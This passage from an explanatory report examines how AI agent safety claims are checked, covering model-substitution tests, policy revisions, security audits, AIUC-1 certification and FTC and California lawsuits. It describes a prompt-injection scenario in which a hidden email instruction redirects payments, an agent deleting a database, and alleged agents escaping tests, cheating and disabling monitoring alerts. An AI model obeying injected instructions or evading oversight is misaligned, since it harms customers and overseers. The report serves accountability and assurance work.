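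Comparing the full text of answers can reveal changes that a count of refusals would miss. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from a company that claims to offer it, counting how many characters match, position by position, in pairs of answers. Suppose pairs from the same source match in 12 places on average, for both sources, but pairs with one answer from each source match in only 9. The distance between the two sources is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both used the same model, it would be close to zero. The test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

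In simulations, the test typically detected a real change about 77% of the time when it used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The changes included hidden watermarks and compression, which makes a model cheaper to run but less precise. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers.

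Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed the test. The paper discloses this, and the team released its software and data so others can check the result. A more general weakness is that the test detects differences whether or not they are harmful. On a coding benchmark, the distance it measured explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of accuracy differences.

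Changes are easier to detect in Llama because anyone can download a trusted copy to compare against. Only the developers have such copies of GPT and Claude, so a customer can compare today's answers only with answers saved earlier. Developers do offer "pinned" versions that are supposed to stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) argues that users have no practical way to verify this. It proposes tracking the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, which some services reveal. In its experiments, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training and cost much less than other methods.

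A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to detect. Suppose a tenth of Porter's requests go to a weaker model that refuses 60% of malicious requests instead of 95%. The overall refusal rate falls only to 91.5%, and comparing 100 runs with 100 gives a z of about 1, which chance could easily produce. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method that looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. Honest providers also choose different settings, but those tend to shift all the answers a little rather than making a few of them very unusual. The company reports that its method detects low rates of substitution with few requests, but it tested the method itself.

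These methods compare text from models, but agents are harder to compare because the world around them changes too. If a supplier redesigns its website, Porter may behave differently even though Porter's vendor has changed nothing. The tester therefore needs fixed copies of the websites and invoices. The tester should also keep the tasks secret from the vendor.

### Promises that change

Safety frameworks can also go out of date. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy, as updated that month, did not fulfil the 2023 commitment.

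Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy did not include in detail.

Anthropic was entitled to revise its voluntary policy, and it followed a defined process in which the board approves changes after consulting a trust that the company describes as independent. But a reader could easily have missed this revision, because Anthropic did not explicitly mention dropping the commitment in its main list of changes, although it discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

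Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause when it revised the policy in February 2026, so anyone who still cites the 2023 version as a promise to pause is using outdated information.

A developer could make such revisions easier to follow by starting the new version with a list of every commitment it has removed or weakened. It could also announce the revisions months before they take effect, so that customers and critics can respond while the old commitments still hold.

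### Dated versions, snapshots and retesting

The easiest remedy for outdated test results is to date them. Porter's vendor could write that its 98% approval rate applies to a named model, system prompt, filter and set of permissions, as tested on 3 March. If the product displayed its current configuration, a customer could see whether the result still applied.

A fixed snapshot, which is a copy of a model that the developer promises not to alter, gives a vendor time to test a replacement before switching. But the developer can still change the filters around the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Developers also retire snapshots. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, customers complained that they had lost a model they relied on, while those who paid for direct access kept it. An old snapshot may also contain a weakness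 that the developer has fixed in newer models.

Change logs are useful when they describe changes in behaviour. A customer can learn about an agent's safety from an entry such as "asks for approval in 96% of test purchases, down from 98%", but not from "better response style". Developers also need to keep testing the live product, because a log can't include faults they haven't noticed.

A rule on retesting should specify in advance which changes require new tests. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less intelligent. It could do the same for changes that might make the agent less safe.

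Porter's vendor should repeat all its safety tests after changing the model, adding a tool or loosening a filter, because any of these could affect Porter's behaviour widely. A small edit to the prompt might need only a short set of tests, including the one on approvals. Developers could reasonably object that retesting delays urgent repairs. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and few customers would have wanted it to wait for thousands of test runs. In an emergency, the vendor could release the repair first, mark the old results as out of date and publish new ones by a fixed deadline.

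## What do security certificates and trust centres prove about an enterprise agent?

Companies that sell agents to other businesses often send buyers to a trust centre, which holds their certificates, audit reports and security policies. Most developers in the AI Agent Index publish no internal safety results, but 25 of the 30 agents have a documented compliance standard. Certificates are therefore the main outside evidence a buyer can find for many business agents. Staufer and colleagues observe that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security rather than through tests of the agent itself.

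An auditor can provide real assurance about how a vendor protects data. The scheme and the vendor's choice of what to include determine whether the auditor also examined what the agent does with that data.

### How accountants and managers produce a SOC 2 report

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant examines a company's controls under standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A control is a rule or mechanism that a company relies on to prevent a problem, such as a rule that former employees lose access within a day.

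For a SOC 2 report, a company's managers describe a system and its controls, and sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. Every report covers security, and the managers decide whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. An accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some reports also describe the tests and their results.

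An accountant's opinion makes a SOC 2 report independent. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, a guide by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a software supplier whose "SOC 2" had a description, a list of controls and a management assertion, but no accountant's opinion. The supplier had written the whole document itself.

A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Most customers require a Type II report, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 2*.

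METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report that covers only security on one of the nonprofit's platforms, as of 1 August 2025. A clean opinion in such a report is evidence that the platform's controls were well designed on that day. It doesn't show that they worked in September, and it doesn't apply to METR's other systems. The Type II report from ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, covers the twelve months to 30 September 2024. ContractPodAI says its controls provided "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, that it kept its commitments.

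Accountants usually test a sample, so they can miss failures even when a Type II report is clean. Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, says that a manager approves every change to Porter's permissions. The accountant checks 25 of the year's 500 changes. If managers had failed to approve 5% of the 500, there would still be about a 27% chance that every change in the sample had been approved.

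The AICPA's criteria are general, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. One vendor might review Porter's permissions every three months, while a rival blocks every payment until the user approves it. Both could receive clean opinions, so a buyer who sees only the SOC 2 logo couldn't tell that the rival's customers have much better protection against a wrong payment.

### ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and FedRAMP

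Strictly speaking, SOC 2 produces a report rather than a certificate, as the software architecture project arc42 explains on its page *SOC 2*. For the two ISO standards, companies obtain certificates from accredited certification bodies. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
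|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The controls that managers describe | The controls were well designed and, for Type II, worked over the period | Any danger that none of the listed controls addresses |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security, within a stated scope | The company looks for security risks and has a working process for dealing with them | Whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an email |
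| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI systems | The company assesses AI risks and gives named people responsibility for them | How any particular agent behaves |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | The service meets the government's requirements at a stated level | Whether an agent inside the service uses its access properly |

FedRAMP gives vendors the least freedom, because the government decides which security requirements a service must meet. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, describes that standard as concerned with organisation-level governance. Buyers may expect it to cover an agent's behaviour too, because it is the only one of the four written specifically for AI. But a company could have an excellent process for assessing AI risks and still sell an agent that fails too often.

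Suppose Porter's vendor has clean results under all four schemes. A supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to change the bank account on an invoice, and Porter obeys. It logs in with its own credentials, uses a permission the customer gave it, sends the change over an encrypted connection and leaves a complete log. The money goes to a thief even though all of those controls worked.

The same is true if Porter exceeds its task, for example by buying a printer when the customer only asked for prices. Security controls mostly separate authorised users from unauthorised ones, and Porter is authorised. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also had a valid token, which the hosting company Railway accepted. An auditor who had checked that Railway rejected invalid tokens could truthfully have reported that the control worked.

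A vendor can still use a SOC 2 report to provide direct evidence about its agent. The report's processing integrity category covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Porter's vendor could add this category and list a software control that blocks each payment until the user approves it. The accountant would then have to test that control.

The AICPA is considering changes that would make such controls more common. The current criteria date from 2017 and, according to arc42, were last revised in 2022. By contrast, 24 of the 30 agents in the Index came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), a draft published in October 2026 adds "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated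 decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

The effect may be modest because, under the current criteria, points of focus help managers and accountants apply a criterion, but a company does not have to satisfy each one. If that rule stays, a vendor could still receive a clean opinion without any test of whether its agent follows malicious instructions.

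### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot's Breeze agents come with a fairly typical set of documents for a buyer to consult. Staufer and colleagues list SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA among HubSpot's "compliance certifications" and note that it has a trust centre. The GDPR is Europe's data protection law, and HIPAA is an American law that covers health information. A claim to comply with either law is a statement about the vendor's legal duties, and a buyer needs to ask who checked it.

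A SOC 2 report on HubSpot could be quite useful. HubSpot's Breeze agents mainly work with internal databases and business tools, and HubSpot limits them through permissions and user roles rather than rules about content. If an accountant found that those permissions worked, a buyer would have good evidence that an agent without access to payroll records could not open them. The buyer would know much less about whether an agent allowed to edit customer records would edit the wrong ones.

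HubSpot also uses PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta, to protect the model. The Index found no published method or results for PacketLabs' penetration test, so a buyer can't tell what the firm attacked. PacketLabs might have tried hundreds of malicious instructions on finished agents or tested only the login page and the servers, and either would be a legitimate penetration test. A one-page summary could give the dates, the parts of the product tested, the number of serious weaknesses and how many HubSpot had fixed. That would show buyers which kind of test it was and reveal very little to attackers.

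Customers are also partly responsible for the result, because they choose which actions need approval. Breeze is one of four agents in the Index that can act on their own but have no documented way for a user to stop them. HubSpot may have such a control but not describe it publicly. The Index describes Breeze as of the end of 2025, so a buyer should check HubSpot's trust centre for newer documents.

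### Why a flaw doesn't make a certificate false

The Index records known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents, including the business platforms Google Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow AI Agents. Only five agents in the Index lack a documented compliance standard, so at least three of the eight have one, and an agent can evidently be certified and still have serious weaknesses.

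Suppose Porter's SOC 2 report covers January to June. In August the vendor gives Porter access to customers' email, and in September a researcher shows that a hidden instruction can make Porter forward invoices to a stranger. The report could still be accurate, because Porter had no access to email during the period it covers and the vendor had not listed any control against hidden instructions.

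Part of the report would be false if it listed a monthly test for prompt injection and the accountant recorded that the vendor had run it every month, when the vendor had never run it. If the vendor had run the test each month and missed the researcher's attack, the report would be accurate but the test would have been too weak.

A flaw in a certified agent is therefore good evidence that the certificate did not protect customers against that kind of attack, though it does little to show that the audit was dishonest. Buyers should give less weight to similar certificates when choosing an agent.

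### The allegations against Delve

A certificate can also be worthless because the company or its auditor didn't do the required work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits, of selling fake compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the two main allegations are that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and that it sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

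In *Delve*, deepdelver also alleges that the company Delve hosted trust pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place. If so, the pages gave buyers false information about those customers' security.

Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports drafts that already contained the auditors' conclusions and test results. Auditors often work from templates, so standard wording in a draft would prove little, but conclusions written before anyone had done the tests would be far more serious. An investigator would need the final reports and the auditors' working papers to find out which happened.

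The allegations remain anonymous and unproven. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It says it will act against members who failed to follow professional standards, and may refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups. Leaving the programme doesn't show whether any audit was false.

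Even if Delve did nothing wrong, its kind of business raises a question about auditors' independence. Software that collects evidence automatically can save a company weeks of work, and an honest auditor can still test that evidence. But if the software company also brings the auditor many customers, the auditor may hesitate to reject its evidence. The AICPA has published ethics guidance on business arrangements between audit firms and providers of SOC 2 tools.

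IANS warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal consequences. A buyer can lower this risk by looking up the accountant who signed the report, checking that the accounting firm is licensed and asking whether it takes part in peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for individual agents, in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to Sensiba, an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorised, says AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

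This is much closer to what a buyer of Porter needs. An auditor who reads the code can find out whether the software enforces Porter's approval rule or the prompt only states it. The attack tests also examine the finished agent rather than the model alone.

The strength of the evidence depends on details that the announcements leave out. Neither Schellman nor Sensiba states how many attacks may succeed before an agent fails the test. If Porter resisted 3,000 independent attacks without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.1% for attacks of that kind. But if AIUC divided the 3,000 evenly among six subjects, only 500 would test security, and the limit for those attacks would be about 0.6%.

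AIUC bases its test scenarios on real incidents, which makes them realistic. But Nasr and colleagues found that an agent can resist known attacks and still fall to an adaptive one. An AIUC-1 certificate would be far more persuasive if AIUC published whether its testers adapt their attacks to each agent and how many attempts they make.

Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but a vendor could change Porter the day after a test and sell the changed version for almost three months before the next test.

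AIUC runs the standard, accredits the auditors, carries out the attack tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance for agents. Other schemes usually separate these roles. With ISO/IEC 42001, for example, ISO publishes the standard, a certification body audits the company, and a separate organisation accredits the certification body. Insurance could work in customers' favour, because an insurer that certifies careless vendors has to pay when their agents fail. But AIUC has no such reason to be strict about harm that its policies don't cover, or about agents that it certifies but does not insure.

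The vendor is normally the auditor's paying client, which creates a conflict of interest. Sensiba, for example, carried out its first AIUC-1 assessment for Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, while AIUC observed the work before giving Sensiba full accreditation. SOC 2 reports involve the same conflict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. Schellman's announcement lists "certification guidance" among its services. This may mean only explaining the requirements, but a buyer could reasonably ask whether it extends to helping design controls.

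In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering, which Desai describes as pairing SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The pairing makes sense, because an accountant can examine the vendor's general controls while AIUC tests the agent. However, Desai's firm sells both services, and the AICPA represents the accountants who would do the work.

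Certified companies have an interest in the standard's reputation too. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and advisers, advertises its AIUC-1 certificate alongside ISO 42001 and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The accounting firm KPMG had its own agent certified and is joining the consortium of security leaders that helps shape the standard.

KPMG also names Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, among the certified companies. Without the date and scope of Cursor's certificate, a reader can't tell whether the assessment missed the weakness, took place after the accident or covered a different part of the product. Researchers could test the value of AIUC-1 by comparing certified and uncertified agents on attacks that neither AIUC nor the vendors had seen.

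### Questions for the vendor

A buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report instead of relying on the logo in the trust centre. Vendors often require a confidentiality agreement before they share it, which is reasonable.

1. Does the system description include Porter? The report may cover the vendor's older accounting software and never mention the agent. The buyer should look for Porter's name, its tools and the model it runs on. The AICPA is also revising the rules for these descriptions, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

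2. Which categories and controls did the accountant test? If the report covers only security, the buyer should not expect evidence that Porter pays the right amount. If it lists a control over payments, the buyer should check whether software enforces that control.

3. What period does it cover? Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers 1 April to 1 October 2025 and carries the date 10 December 2025. The AICPA allows companies to use its logo for twelve months from the report's date, so the logo could still be on display 14 months after the period ended. The vendor may offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed since then, but that letter is another self-report.

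4. What exceptions did the accountant find? An exception is a case in which a control did not work. A report can contain exceptions and still have a clean opinion if the accountant considers them minor. If 2 of 25 sampled payments lacked approval, a buyer who plans to give Porter a payment card may disagree with the accountant.

5. Which subcontractors does the report leave out? A vendor may exclude a supplier's controls from the examination, a practice that accountants call the carve-out method. Agent vendors often rely on another company's model, so the supplier matters a great deal. If Porter's vendor excludes the company behind the model, the buyer needs that company's report too.

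6. What must the customer do? SOC 2 reports often list controls that work only if customers do their part, such as removing old user accounts. For Porter, the list might include setting a spending limit.

7. Who signed the report, and what other business does that firm have with the vendor? The buyer should also ask whether the firm helped to design the controls, or received the work through the vendor's compliance software.

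If the description doesn't include Porter, the report is evidence only about the company that sells the agent. The buyer should then ask for the results of tests on Porter itself, including how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

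## What happens when a safety or marketing claim is false?

In the United States, a company that makes a false claim about its agent's safety can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies and sue them. States have similar laws, and California sued OpenAI under one of them in November 2026.

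### The test for deception

Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, which means likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that a seller's express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. It does not have to find anyone who was actually deceived. The test does not consider the seller's intentions, so a vendor can break the law by making a false claim that it believes.

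The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives, so an accurate sentence in small print may not correct a false headline. It also considers the audience, so a vendor that writes for security engineers can assume more knowledge than one that advertises to the public.

Sellers also need evidence, which the FTC (1984) calls a "reasonable basis", before they make an objective claim. A company that writes "tests prove" must already have tests that prove the claim. For other claims, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts would consider reasonable. The law firm Kelley Drye advises in *Advertising and Marketing Standards* that safety claims generally need stronger evidence than most, and that tests should fit the specific claim and produce results that are statistically significant at the 95% level.

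Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, advertises that Porter blocks 99% of attacks but has never tested that claim. A year later, a test happens to confirm the figure. The vendor still broke the law by publishing an untested claim, although the FTC says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that has since been proved true.

Approval by an industry's own regulatory group does not automatically protect a company from FTC action, so a vendor with a private certificate such as AIUC-1 should still expect to need evidence for each claim it makes.

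### Three sentences from Porter's sales page

"The safest agent" is the hardest of the three claims to challenge. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it once rejected the defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase added weight to other inflated claims. Porter's vendor may face little legal risk if it uses "the safest agent" alone in a slogan. If the phrase instead appears above a chart comparing Porter with its rivals, customers could reasonably read it as a factual comparison, and the vendor would need fair tests of all the products in the chart.

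"Blocks 99% of attacks" is an objective claim, and most readers would assume the number came from a test. If 10 of 1,000 independent test attacks succeed, Porter has blocked 99% of them, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the attackers' success rate is about 1.7%. On a strict reading of Kelley Drye's advice, the vendor could then claim only that Porter blocks at least 98%. It could claim at least 99% only if no more than four of the 1,000 attacks succeeded.

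The word "attacks" is also ambiguous. If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If 99% is the share of attempts blocked, the claim would badly mislead a customer who took it to mean that 99% of attackers fail. The seller would also need to say if it had tested only old, published attacks.

"Always asks before paying" is the easiest claim to prove false, because one unapproved payment disproves it. Few would dispute that it is material, since it is an express claim about the customer's money. Clean test runs cannot prove "always", so the vendor would have to show that its software blocks unapproved payments. Saying in the terms of service that Porter "may make mistakes" might not protect the vendor, because the FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not correct a deceptive message.

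The FTC is more reluctant to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. This reluctance is unlikely to protect Porter's vendor, because a customer might use Porter for months before it skips an approval, and the first failure could be expensive.

Selective reporting, such as publishing results for only three of ten kinds of attack, is harder to classify. An omission is deceptive if it makes a claim misleading, but the FTC does not require sellers to disclose everything consumers would find useful. A vendor that publishes the three results under the heading "Porter resists attacks" has probably created a false impression. The case for deception is much weaker if the vendor names the three attacks and claims nothing about others.

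### Air AI's tireless sales agent

The FTC has already applied this law to a company that sold agents. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, whose "conversational AI" was supposed to hold long phone calls and take actions in more than 5,000 applications. In *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* (2025), the law firm Perkins Coie counts it as the third case under the Trump administration about "AI washing", which means making unfounded claims about what an AI product can do.

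Air AI told customers that its agent could replace a full-time sales representative. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), it advertised that the agent "requires zero management" and "never fails to deliver consistent performance". The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or take down an email address. It also alleged that customers had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask, and that some never received the agent.

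The FTC's account of these failures relies heavily on customers' experiences. One customer spent months preparing an agent to answer questions about house plans for a building company. The agent read private parts of its script aloud, hung up on people and invented answers when the script had none. He decided he could not show it to the company. A few such stories do not show how often the agent failed, but the FTC did not need a failure rate to challenge a claim that it "never fails".

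Besides the agent's performance, the FTC's case covered the business coaching and licences to resell the agent that Air AI sold for up to $100,000. The FTC alleged that the company took about $19 million from customers by promising large earnings and refunds that it rarely paid. In August 2024, one of the owners admitted in an email to several customers that the company was "completely out of cash", yet it kept selling licences.

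The FTC settled the case with a proposed order that includes an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because Air AI and its operators could not pay. They would have to pay $50,000, about a quarter of one per cent of the money they allegedly took. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product. It takes effect only once a judge signs it.

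The case shows that exaggerated claims about an agent can lead to a lawsuit, and that the FTC counts small businesses among the consumers it protects. It is less informative about safety claims, because the dispute was about performance, earnings and refunds. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on how much evidence a vendor needs before calling an agent reliable.

### The FTC's inquiry into the large developers

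The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

Little else is public. Keith (2026) reported the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that an FTC spokesperson had declined to give details and that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. News outlets reported in mid-October that the FTC had issued subpoenas.

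The inquiry is therefore not yet evidence that any company made a false claim. The silence also doesn't mean that the companies have satisfied the FTC. Since 1984, the agency's policy has been to request evidence for advertising claims privately, and it rarely makes such investigations public before they end. If the current inquiry covers advertising claims, outsiders may see the companies' evidence only if the FTC sues or publishes a settlement.

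### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters, this is the first suit by a state over cyberattacks that AI models carried out on their own. No court has ruled on the allegations below.

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety. That law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on OpenAI having said anything false.

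California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard (2026), a California news site. The attorney general's office says that the company meanwhile ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He also points to OpenAI's own report, in early October, that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

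OpenAI's admissions support part of this account. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that staff had received an alarm two weeks earlier and advised that the test could continue. It has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These admissions are evidence of poor oversight, but to show deception, the state must also establish what OpenAI told the public about its oversight, and when. For example, a promise to improve monitoring would be very different from a statement that staff already watched every test.

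In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office also refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have caused no harm outside OpenAI. The number is still higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, so if it is accurate, the company told the state about more cases than it told its customers.

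Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the office's view that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". That is speculation, though OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of incidents with their dates and consequences.

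OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it, since Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations' systems. But this doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests, and most of the steps Pusateri listed came after the attack.

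California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the total would be $500 million. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

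Other states have made similar allegations about OpenAI's chatbot. Florida claims, in a suit described by its Attorney General's Office, that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit concerns harm to people who talk to the chatbot, including minors, rather than the behaviour of agents.

### California's law on frontier developers

Neither of California's claims against OpenAI rests directly on the state's newer AI law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. SB 53 prohibits developers that train models using the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

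SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A careless statement is not excused just because the developer believed it. The FTC's test for deception has no such exception, so an honest and careful developer that turns out to be wrong is safer under SB 53.

Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Large developers can also be penalised for failing to follow their own framework, so a voluntary promise is enforceable for as long as it remains in the framework.

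Most claims on an agent's sales page fall outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If Porter's vendor lied about payment approvals, the FTC could act, but SB 53 would not apply because the harm is too small and the vendor does not train the model.

### Does liability make safety claims more accurate?

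Liability for false claims gives a company a reason to check a claim before publishing it, and makes it riskier for a careless company to copy a careful one's claims.

How well penalties deter false claims depends on their size and the chance of having to pay them. Suppose a false claim earns a vendor an extra $2 million, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering and punishing it. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for the claim to lose money on average. The money due from Air AI's operators was far too little to deter a company that expects to be insolvent by the time anyone sues. Large developers can afford to pay and have reputations to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter them more.

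Companies may also respond by making vaguer claims. *FTC Order Provisions*, an article in the Pepperdine Law Review (1987), observes that when regulators forbid an explicit form of misrepresentation, advertisers "fall back to less obvious forms". Agent vendors could easily do the same. If Porter's vendor claims that it "always asks before paying", one unapproved payment exposes the vendor to a lawsuit. Claiming that it is "built with your safety in mind" carries almost no legal risk, but gives the customer almost no information. SB 53 gives large developers a similar incentive to be vague, because a framework with few specific commitments is easier to follow.

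Some critics of advertising regulation worry more that it will suppress useful claims. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* that regulators should weigh the harm of a false claim against the benefit of a true one. It cites cereal makers that advertised the health benefits of their products. Other companies joined in, and the public learned more about food, while an error would have done little harm. The argument is weaker for agents, since a customer who believes a false claim about payments may lose a lot of money. It still applies to a small vendor with a true and useful claim that would be expensive to prove. The FTC already considers the cost of evidence, so it need not demand 30,000 test runs from such a vendor.

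A vendor that makes no claims about its product still takes some legal risk. The FTC considers that anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a vendor whose purchasing agent regularly pays the wrong people could be liable even if it never advertised the agent's accuracy. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These rules limit what a vendor gains by keeping quiet, but they don't require it to publish its test results.

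Fear of lawsuits could damage incident reporting the most. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may conclude that candour is dangerous. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so secrecy carries a legal risk too. OpenAI did report another incident two days after the suit, though a minor one. Courts and regulators could reduce this fear by lowering penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and in full.

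A vendor can avoid much of the risk and still be specific by publishing a dated test result instead of a promise. If the vendor describes a March result fairly, the description stays true even if its agent acts without a required approval in April.

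## Who checks developers' claims, and on what terms?

Courts and regulators usually examine a developer's safety claims after something has gone wrong. An outside assessor can examine them sooner, but needs access to the developer's records and staff. The developer normally writes the contract, which largely determines what the assessor can find out and how much of that reaches the public.

### Four levels of assurance

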